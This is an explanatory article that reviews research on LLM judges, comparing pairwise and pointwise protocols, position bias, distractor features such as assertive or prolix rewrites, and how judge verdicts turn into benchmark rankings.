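# Pairwise and pointwise LLM judges: how superficial features sway comparisons and scores

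## Two ways to ask a language model for a judgement

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate answers, usually ones written by other language models. People use LLM judges to rank models and to label training data. In a benchmark, a judge evaluates many models' answers to the same prompts, and the results are compiled into a leaderboard. In labeling, a judge replaces paid human annotators in choosing the better answer, and its choices are used to train the next model.

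Researchers began using language models as judges because open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words between an answer and a reference text, often miss fluency, coherence and creativity, according to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Human raters do better but are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its usual name and made it credible by showing that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

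There are two common ways to ask a language model to judge answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to one prompt and names the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In absolute (or pointwise) scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it on a fixed scale. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that superficial features sway judges more when they compare than when they score. Other work, much of it from 2026, finds that comparison is more reliable and better at distinguishing between answers. Whether these results conflict depends partly on how each protocol turns a model's raw output into a verdict.

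### Pairwise comparison and the order problem

Jeong and colleagues give an example that works for both protocols. The task is to write a witty headline that sums up an article about a study linking spinach to intelligence. Answer A is "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" Answer B is "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The human label marks A as better, but the LLM judge chose B when it compared the two.

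The evaluator puts the prompt and both headlines into one message, states the criterion, and asks the judge to answer A, B or, where the test allows it, a tie. Some evaluators have the judge explain its reasoning before answering. Tripathi and colleagues instead measure how much weight the model gives to each of the three possible answers.

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first, and the order can strongly affect the verdict. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Newer judges still have the problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often from the first slot than from the second, with a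 gap of 25 points for the worst-affected system. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B the same answers in both orders, and it picked whichever came first more than 99% of the time.

The standard correction is to run both orders and average. Write F(i,j) for the probability that the judge prefers answer i when i comes first and j second, counting a tie as half a win. The corrected preference for i over j is

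p_ij = ½[F(i,j) + 1 − F(j,i)]

The term 1 − F(j,i) is the probability that i wins from the second slot. In an invented example, the judge prefers headline A with probability 0.60 when A comes first, and B with probability 0.80 when B comes first. Without position bias, these two probabilities would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.4. The formula gives A a preference of ½(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.40 and B the remaining 0.60, so B wins.

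Evaluators who see only the final letters need another rule. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only when the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. The judge in the example picks a different headline in each order, so the headlines tie under that rule. The same judge and headlines can therefore produce a win or a tie, depending on which rule the evaluator uses.

Swapping the order also requires two calls per comparison, which *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) notes may be a poor use of a budget. The paper instead adds a single correction for the favoured position to the model that turns comparisons into rankings. Many researchers appear to do neither. In Anand's audit, only 15.9% of papers reporting a judged comparison between systems controlled the presentation order.

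Averaging removes the favouritism, but it cannot recover the preferences that the bias hides. If a judge always picks the first answer, F(i,j) and F(j,i) both equal 1, so p_ij is one half for every pair, however much the answers differ in quality. A milder bias hides only part of the preference. If F(i,j) is 0.98 and F(j,i) is 0.90, the formula gives 0.54, which suggests near-indifference. *DIAL* (2026) instead averages the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives 0.70 for the same figures. Both methods give the same winner, so the difference matters only when the size of the preference is used to measure the quality gap or the judge's sensitivity to quality. Liu and colleagues calculate that a judge which picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time will appear, after averaging, about 36% as sensitive to small quality differences as it really is.

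### Absolute scoring, and how two scores become a preference

For absolute scoring, the evaluator sends each headline in its own message, with the same criterion, and asks for a number. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1–10, Tripathi and colleagues used 1–7, and Anand used 0–5. Because each prompt contains only one headline, there is no order to swap.

The simple method takes the single most likely score. A finer one looks at the probability P(k) that the model assigns to every score k on the scale and computes the weighted mean, Σ k·P(k). With invented probabilities on a seven-point scale, the headlines might come out like this:

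| | P(4) | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Headline B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 6 | 5.9 |

The headlines tie at 6 on most likely score. The weighted score separates them because it takes every possible score into account, and the judge put more than a third of its probability for A on a 4. The two methods can also rank headlines in opposite orders. A third headline with probability 0.4 on a 7 and 0.3 each on a 3 and a 4 would have a most likely score of 7, ahead of B, but a weighted score of 4.9, well behind it. Calculating the weighted score requires access to the model's probabilities, which is one reason Tripathi and colleagues used only open models as judges.

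Two scores give a preference for the response with the higher score, or a tie if they are equal. The experimenter largely controls how often ties occur. Whole-number scores on a short scale are often equal, while weighted means almost never are unless someone rounds them or sets a margin for ties. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on the test set that permits ties and weighted means on the one that does not. This is sensible, but on the first set, a judge that gives both responses a 6 when the human chose a winner is marked wrong, even if its probabilities favoured that winner.

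When a judge's separate scores for two answers are converted into a preference, the result may differ from the same judge's choice in a direct comparison. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then not choose the first when comparing them directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency between the two formats. For GPT-5-Chat, judging without written reasoning, consistency was 0.736 on the easier of two question sets and 0.546 on that set's safety questions.

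Some evaluators combine the two formats by showing the judge both answers and asking it to score each one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that the two scores are not independent, because the model has already written the first when it produces the second. For studying what sways a judge, this format is closer to pairwise comparison than to pointwise scoring, even though the judge outputs scores.

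### Distractor features

A distractor feature is a property of an answer that is irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply. Tripathi and colleagues make this precise. Take a prompt x, an answer y and a criterion p (here p stands for the criterion, not a probability). Rewrite y so that it gains a feature f, and call the result y_f. If R is the judge's evaluation, then distracted evaluation occurs when

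R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p) although p(y) = p(y_f)

The judgement changes even though quality on the stated criterion stays the same. For example, one prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords, and bullet points in one of the paragraphs. The judge must assess only the format. Rewriting the answer in a more commanding tone doesn't change the paragraphs, keywords or bullet points, so it should not change the verdict.

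They test three such features: assertiveness, prolixity (longer and more elaborate wording) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). They instruct the rewriting model to leave the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes.

Under absolute scoring, a distracted judge gives y and y_f different scores. Under comparison, the right verdict is a tie, and picking either one is a mistake. If the protocol doesn't allow ties, the judge has to pick one, so only a consistent preference for y_f over many pairs is evidence of distraction.

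Whether a feature is superficial depends heavily on the criterion. Length doesn't affect whether an answer contains three paragraphs, but it may well affect which of two answers is more helpful, since longer answers often contain more. A script can confirm that two answers satisfy the same formatting rules. No such script exists for general helpfulness, so for open-ended answers the condition p(y) = p(y_f) rests partly on the assumption that the rewriting was careful enough to preserve quality.

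Researchers have reported these biases since the method was introduced. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding rephrased copies of their numbered lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded answer better 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

### MT-Bench and LLMBar-Adversarial

Much of the argument over the two protocols runs on two sets of answer pairs with human labels.

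MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding, with ordinary answers from six models. 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, supplied about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Jeong and colleagues use 1,131 of these human judgements, all on first turns, with ties allowed. The labels are noisy. When ties count, two humans agreed on only 63% of first-turn verdicts, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. A judge may therefore score well below 100% on MT-Bench because it disagrees with the labels where people also disagree with each other.

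LLMBar, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. A hundred are natural pairs from existing datasets. The other 319 form LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. There is no tie option, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels they checked. A label can still be open to argument, as with the spinach headlines, where B does summarise the study.

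The largest group, 134 pairs, compares a weak model's answer to the right instruction with a stronger writer's answer to a similar but different one, so the bad answer is polished but answers the wrong question. GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction for another 92 pairs. It wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer directly for 47 more, and the researchers built the last 46 pairs by hand.

The researchers then filtered the candidate pairs for difficulty. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are therefore ones that pairwise judges had already failed, and no pointwise judge took part in the selection. This biases the set against pairwise judging, at least for judges that resemble ChatGPT in 2023, but the selection method alone does not show how far the bias extends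 to other models.

### Which benchmarks compare and which score

The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging depends partly on how many calls each needs. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 380 calls per prompt, while scoring takes 20. Pairwise verdicts also need a statistical model to turn them into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) also uses. This model gives each system i a strength θ_i such that i beats j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i)).

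Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval keep the pairwise format but need far fewer comparisons because they pair every model with a single anchor model (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). When people use MT-Bench to benchmark models rather than to test judges, they usually rely on 1–10 scores.

Newer benchmarks for agents, which complete long tasks and hand in files, also differ in which method they use. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GDPval-AA v2.1, a test of professional work, uses pairwise comparison by a panel of judges. Harvey LAB-AA, which covers legal work, and APEX-Agents-AA, which covers professional services, grade each submission by itself against a rubric. AA-Briefcase, from the same firm, uses both methods. According to Artificial Analysis, it uses pass-or-fail checks to test whether a submission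 followed its instructions and reached the right conclusions, and pairwise comparisons to judge which of two submissions is more rigorous and which is more professionally presented. Polish is part of the criterion for presentation, so it is not a distractor there.

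## The case that comparison magnifies superficial features

The case against pairwise comparison rests mainly on two sets of experiments. Jeong and colleagues used pairs in which the worse answer already looked better. Tripathi and colleagues took existing answers and changed only their style. Both teams had the same models judge the same answers pairwise and pointwise, so the gaps they found come from the protocol rather than the choice of judge.

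### Scoring and comparison on adversarial pairs

Jeong and colleagues ran five judges on the 319 pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial under both protocols, using weighted scores on a scale of 1 to 5. Both prompts told the judge to put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Scoring (%) | Comparison (%) | Gap (points) |
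|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 1.9 |

(The paper prints 61.4 as Llama's pairwise accuracy in one place, but its full breakdown by type of pair shows that this is the scoring figure.)

Every judge did better when scoring than when comparing, but the gap was smaller for stronger judges. It was 52 pairs for GPT-3.5 and only 6 for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, which dates from 2024.

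Guessing would get half of these pairs right. GPT-3.5 did much worse when comparing, choosing the polished wrong answer almost two times in three. When scoring, it did about as well as guessing, so scoring removed the pull towards the wrong answer but didn't make the judge any good at finding the right one. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for scoring, since it was well above chance with both methods and still gained ten points from scoring.

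The size of the gap is questionable. ChatGPT judges' errors helped determine which pairs were included, so GPT-3.5's pairwise result in particular is probably too low. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned for judging, also show large gaps (48.9% against 39.2% for Prometheus 2), but pairs that mislead one judge in a comparison may well mislead others. The gap also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 46.1% and 42.3%, which cuts its gap from 16 points to under 4.

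Scoring's advantage also depends on what is wrong with the bad answer, and is clearest when that answer responds to a similar but different instruction. On the largest group of such pairs, GPT-4o-mini got 77.6% right by scoring and 62.7% by comparing. On the 47 pairs where GPT-4 had directly written an attractive but unhelpful answer, scoring did no better than comparing for four of the five judges. That group is small, but the result suggests that scoring helps most when a judge can spot the defect by checking one answer against its instruction. On ordinary answers the advantage disappears, and on MT-Bench it reverses for four of the five judges.

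### Correct criticisms behind wrong verdicts

When a pairwise judge chooses a polished but flawed answer, it may have missed the flaw, or identified it and chosen the answer anyway. To find out, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge (GPT-3.5, going by the accuracy figures) to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. Two of the researchers then read its explanations for 100 randomly sampled wrong verdicts. In 64 cases, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

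In one example, the judge compared two headlines about spinach. It praised headline A, which people preferred, for its play on words and for summing up the topic. It criticised headline B as slightly sensational and perhaps too informal, but still chose B. One weakness it listed for A was that readers might find it slightly less engaging than B, so it was already comparing the headlines when it was supposed to be assessing A on its own.

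The figure of 64 is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt required at least one weakness for each answer, so the judge had to criticise the bad answer whether or not the criticism mattered. The researchers did the reading themselves, and they acknowledge that focusing on the bad answer's weaknesses may have made the check less reliable.

Newer evidence also complicates the idea that the reasoning is right and only the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, using only comparisons. They showed people some of the judges' explanations, without the answers, and asked which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge had chosen wrongly, readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right verdict from only 2%. Both findings can hold if a judge mentions the flaw but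 gives it too little weight. The spinach explanation fits this pattern, since sensationalism and informality are minor complaints about a headline meant to be witty.

If judges fail at weighing flaws, asking them to explain more may not help. Jeong and colleagues tested six judges on LLMBar-Adversarial and found that asking for a brief explanation before the verdict lowered pairwise accuracy for four of them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

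### The job-interview explanation and research on people

Jeong and colleagues explain their result with the analogy of an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job. Alice speaks more fluently, while Bob may have stronger technical skills. An interviewer who sees them side by side easily notices the difference in fluency and may choose Alice because of it. An interviewer who sees one candidate at a time can measure them only against the job's requirements. In the same analogy, comparison can help if Alice and Bob speak equally well, because seeing both gives the interviewer more information.

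The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s for support, which it summarizes as finding that people rely on limited information when a task is complex, and that distraction and overload make their decisions worse. These findings about how much a person has to process at once give a reason to expect comparison to be harder, but they don't show that people judge options more superficially when they see them together than when they see them separately.

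Research that tests this contrast directly has found cases where comparison makes people less superficial. In 1996, Christopher Hsee described an experiment with two used music dictionaries. People who saw only one of them valued the one with the intact cover more highly. People who saw both preferred the one with a torn cover, because it had twice as many entries. People can judge a torn cover on its own, but the number of entries means little without another to compare it with. In a 2016 study of hiring, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that evaluators who considered one candidate at a time relied on gender stereotypes, while those who compared candidates chose based on past performance.

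The human evidence doesn't support the interview story as told. Bob's technical skill is hard to judge alone, so comparison should help him. But LLMBar may be different. A judge can check whether an answer follows its instruction without seeing another answer, so a second answer adds little information about that but does add a contrast in polish. This would reconcile the human evidence with the LLMBar results, though it remains a conjecture because the LLMBar experiments measure accuracy and don't isolate what the judge attends to.

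### Changing the style and keeping the quality

The two answers in an LLMBar pair differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what misled the judge. Tripathi and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They built IFEval-TweakSet, which has 400 prompts like the one about paying taxes. They adapted the prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction-following with rules that a script can check. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three formatting rules in each prompt and then rewrote them in the three distractor styles.

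Two of the rewriting prompts did not quite match their style names. The prolix prompt specified dense, academic language but not more words, and the sycophantic prompt specified exceptional politeness and support, which is milder than flattery.

The judges were Llama and Qwen models, one small and one large from each family. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT judges because GPT models had written or rewritten the answers. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie.

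MT-Bench has no checkable rules, so the researchers used a two-stage test there. First, the judge evaluated a pair of ordinary answers to establish a baseline preference. Then o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrote whichever answer the judge had ranked lower, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The researchers counted a preference flip if the judge now favoured the rewritten answer. The table gives both results, with flips averaged over the three styles.

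| Judge | Ties, scoring (%) | Ties, comparison (%) | Flips, scoring (%) | Flips, comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

The difference in tie rates is very large, but avoiding ties suggests distraction only if the judge favours the rewritten answers, as these judges did. The larger models favoured assertiveness most, while the smaller ones often favoured prolixity. A good judge should produce high tie rates like those under scoring, although a scale with seven values also makes ties more likely.

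Newer judges still avoid ties in pairwise comparisons. The five best judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes all gave the same verdict when the human annotator disagreed. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

On MT-Bench, judges flipped about 35% of the time when comparing responses and about 9% of the time when scoring them. Flip rates ranged from 25.5% (Qwen2.5-72B with assertive rewrites) to 42.5% (Llama-3.3-70B, also with assertive rewrites) for comparison, and from 7% to 12% for scoring.

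It is less clear how much of that 35% is due to the distractors themselves. Averaged over the judges, assertive, prolix and sycophantic rewrites produced flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. A commanding tone, academic vocabulary and extreme politeness are unlikely to sway judges equally, so much of the effect may come from having o3-mini rewrite the answer at all, especially when the original came from a weak model such as Alpaca-13B. A rewrite can make an answer clearer without changing its facts, and clarity is part of quality on open-ended questions. The experiment did not include a neutral paraphrase, which would have separated these effects. However, scoring judges saw the same kinds of rewrite and flipped about a quarter as often, so the difference between the protocols still needs explaining.

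### Assertive answers that break the rules

The severity experiment avoids most of these problems. For each IFEval-TweakSet prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that obeyed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. Tripathi and colleagues then made only the rule-breaking answers more assertive. To judge correctly, the two large judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had to rank the compliant answer higher.

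When the tone was unchanged, judges usually identified the compliant answer under both protocols, and they did so more reliably the more rules the other answer broke. Adding an assertive tone sharply reduced accuracy under comparison, though the drop was smaller when the bad answer broke all three rules than when it broke one or two. Accuracy under scoring stayed about the same.

This is better evidence than the flip rates, because a script can confirm that the assertive rewrite is still the worse answer. The judge also has to score the compliant answer strictly higher, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would fail. The pattern is what one would expect if tone and rule-breaking had opposite effects on the judge's verdict, and tone had the larger effect when the violation was small. The result covers one distractor, one criterion and two judges, and formatting rules are unusually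 easy to check from a single answer, so it may not carry over to judgements such as how insightful an essay is.

### Verdicts that change without a distractor

An LLM judge's verdict on the same pair of answers can change from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1–10. On average, 13.6% of pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

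The data don't quite establish Yagubyan's conclusion that comparison produces winners where there is no real difference in quality. Yagubyan tested whether one model's answers scored higher over all 29 tasks, so differences in opposite directions on individual tasks would cancel out. Within a task, averaging 50 scores removes most of the noise. Yagubyan reports a spread of about 0.6 points, which gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of roughly 0.12. Gaps of 0.19 to 0.36 could therefore be small but real. If they are, a judge that picks the slightly better answer most of the time is working correctly.

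Yagubyan added no superficial features to the answers, so the study measures instability rather than distraction. It is still relevant to interpreting flip rates, because some borderline verdicts will change whatever the experimenter does. The 13.6% cannot simply be subtracted from Tripathi and colleagues' 35%, since Yagubyan let the judges sample their verdicts at random and Tripathi and colleagues worked from the models' probabilities. When Yagubyan turned random sampling off, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Scores were unstable too, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on any single score.

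### Stronger and newer judges

Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that the problem lessens as judges improve, but Tripathi and colleagues found no consistent trend. Under comparison, Llama-3.3-70B flipped more often than the 3B model from the same family, while the larger Qwen model flipped less often than the smaller one. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that LLMBar tests whether a judge can recognise a definite mistake, which strong models do well, whereas the flip test often involves two acceptable answers, which give a capable judge less basis for choosing.

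No published experiment appears to have tested text judges from 2026 with the same distractors under both pairwise and pointwise protocols. The 2026 studies that measure length bias in text judges mostly use only pairwise comparison, and they report different amounts of remaining bias.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. It tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, and for all of them the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011. Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation, and a figure this low may mean the measure is missing something. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for people. On overall quality, judges favored the longer answer about nine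 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long as the other, but no more often when the lengths were similar.

Other work finds that the bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges on items whose quality and wordiness varied independently. It found a preference for wordiness in Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek models and in GPT-4o-mini.

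The closest thing to a current test of both protocols concerns speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge audio recordings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a clip was made 6 decibels louder and nothing else changed, all five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder version, choosing it 58% of the time on average. Scores changed much less. One judge gave both versions the same score and still preferred the louder one when comparing them. But human listeners chose the louder clip 61% of the time, so the judges were no more susceptible than people.

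Judges made a clearer error with wording. Those that compared responses preferred a richer phrasing of the same meaning 71% of the time, against 55% for listeners, while those that scored each response separately had no consistent preference. Scoring did not remove every bias, however. When Huo and colleagues played recordings of the same speaker reading the same sentence in different moods, four of the five scoring judges gave different ratings depending on the emotion.

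## The case for comparison, and whether scores are robust or only coarse

Jeong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence both for and against comparison. On ordinary, non-adversarial answers, their judges agreed with people more often when comparing than when scoring. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparison | RewardBench-Chat, scoring | RewardBench-Chat, comparison |
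|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

The MT-Bench scores were whole numbers, so two answers could easily tie. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when scoring but better when comparing. A stronger model is unlikely to be worse at recognising good answers, so GPT-4o probably gave equal scores to many pairs where people preferred one answer.

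RewardBench-Chat has 358 pairs taken from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and none of its labels is a tie. The researchers used weighted scores there, which almost never tie, and comparison still did better for all four judges. But GPT-4o's gap was only 3.6 points, or about 13 pairs, down from 17 points on the other set. The two sets contain different pairs, so ties may not explain the whole drop, and GPT-3.5's gap widened. On LLMBar-Adversarial, comparison did 1.9 points worse than weighted scoring for GPT-4o, so for that judge, at least, the protocol matters little when the scores are weighted.

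### Rankings that match true accuracy

Benchmarks usually need to rank models, which means combining thousands of verdicts. In a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Remeli and Hardt tested whether comparisons produce the right ranking. They used five benchmarks with correct answers, so that the right ranking was known. The benchmarks ranged from school maths to graduate-level science, and any multiple-choice options were removed so that models had to write their answers out. A judge saw two answers to a question, without the correct one, and picked the one it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking of 10 to 27 models, depending on the benchmark.

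With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and only 6–9% of model pairs came out in the wrong order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, 20% of pairs came out in the wrong order.

Remeli and Hardt also had the judge label each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are labels rather than scores on a scale, so they test the usual pointwise protocol only indirectly. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, direct labelling ranked models slightly better than comparison did on four benchmarks. But on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, direct labelling put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order, almost double the figure for comparison. With o3, a much stronger judge, direct labelling was slightly better on average.

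Comparison therefore helps weak judges, but not consistently. On all five benchmarks, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, ranked models better by comparing answers than by labelling them, while Google's Gemma 3 27B did better on SimpleQA by labelling. Part of the SimpleQA result comes from how the experiment handled refusals to answer. The researchers removed refusals from the comparisons, but a judge labelling answers had to recognise them. Phi-4 labelled about 77% of them incorrect, which lowered the ranking of models that decline when unsure.

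### How biased verdicts can still produce a good ranking

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. Style could easily have decided many of these. The researchers therefore added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for answer length, headers, bold text, lists, and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. Correcting for these features barely changed the rankings.

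One feature, echo, did strongly affect individual verdicts. Remeli and Hardt use the term for when a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. They added echo to one answer in each of 500 pairs where both answers were right or both wrong. Before the change, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, echo had no clear effect, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect of up to 21 points.

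Weaker models echo more, so echo didn't spoil the ranking. GPT-4o never echoed, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B echoed in 98% of its answers. A judge that penalises echo will therefore tend to favour the more accurate model even when both answers are correct.

A judge's bias can also leave a ranking intact when the feature it favors is unrelated to quality. Suppose the judge favors assertive answers. If every model writes assertively, the advantage cancels out in each pair. If assertive answers are scattered at random among the models, each model gains from the bias about as often as it loses, so the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same.

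The ranking fails when one model adopts the favoured style and the others don't. Suppose three models have Bradley–Terry strengths of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and an assertive tone adds 0.3. If only the weakest model becomes assertive, its apparent strength rises to 0.3 and it moves into second place. Asking more questions won't help, because the tone adds the same advantage every time. A correction could remove this advantage, but only if someone measures assertiveness, which was not among Remeli and Hardt's features. They also didn't test models optimised to win comparisons.

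Tripathi and colleagues ran a version of this test on MT-Bench. They ranked six models using Elo ratings, which, like Bradley–Terry strengths, are calculated from wins and losses, and then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to be more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed sharply under comparison. The ratings moved less under scoring, but that ranking was poor to begin with, since it placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

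### How reliable one judge can be

Anand asked how far a benchmark with one judge can be trusted to separate systems, meaning models with a particular prompt set-up. The measure is reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in systems' average results that reflects lasting differences between the systems. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. Adding questions raises reliability, but only up to a ceiling:

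ceiling = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems that all judges would agree on, and σ_sj² is the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. The ceiling falls when a judge favours one system more than other judges do, and adding questions only measures that preference more precisely. Equal harshness towards every system has no effect on the ceiling, because it cancels out when two systems are compared. If the two variances were 0.06 and 0.04, the ceiling would be 0.6, however long the test.

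On MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, Anand found a ceiling of 0.600 with a panel of nine judges. Three of the nine were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798. Using MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling, from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material.

Under comparison, the ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), though only 11 systems had complete data. Four judges compared each system with GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, in both orders. Leaving out the 2023 models, which are obviously weaker and so make systems easier to separate, lowered the ceiling to between 0.954 and 0.974 and the bottom of the interval to 0.824.

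The contrast with MT-Bench overstates what comparison adds, because the two tests used different systems and judges, and Anand doesn't say that the 24 questions came from MT-Bench. Anand's claim that even the bottom of each interval is above every ceiling found under scoring is true of the nine-judge panel, but the six current judges reached 0.829 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.918 on Arena-Hard by scoring.

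Comparison also gives the system shown first an 8.6-point advantage. This is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Even with both orders balanced, a test with one judge and 500 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

A high ceiling does not rule out distraction either. If every judge favours assertive answers, they will agree on which systems are better, and their shared bias will count towards σ_s² as though it were quality. Anand notes that reliability is not validity in general. On a set of human-rated summaries, adding judges and items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The flips that Tripathi and colleagues report are therefore compatible with Anand's high ceiling.

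### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge can also help when a model is in use, through best-of-n selection, where the model writes several answers to a prompt and the judge picks one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each prompt from 0 to 100.

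GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67% of pairs tied. The reference labels that stood in for true quality tied in only 16% of pairs. Ties matter here because the system has to choose among the tied answers at random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

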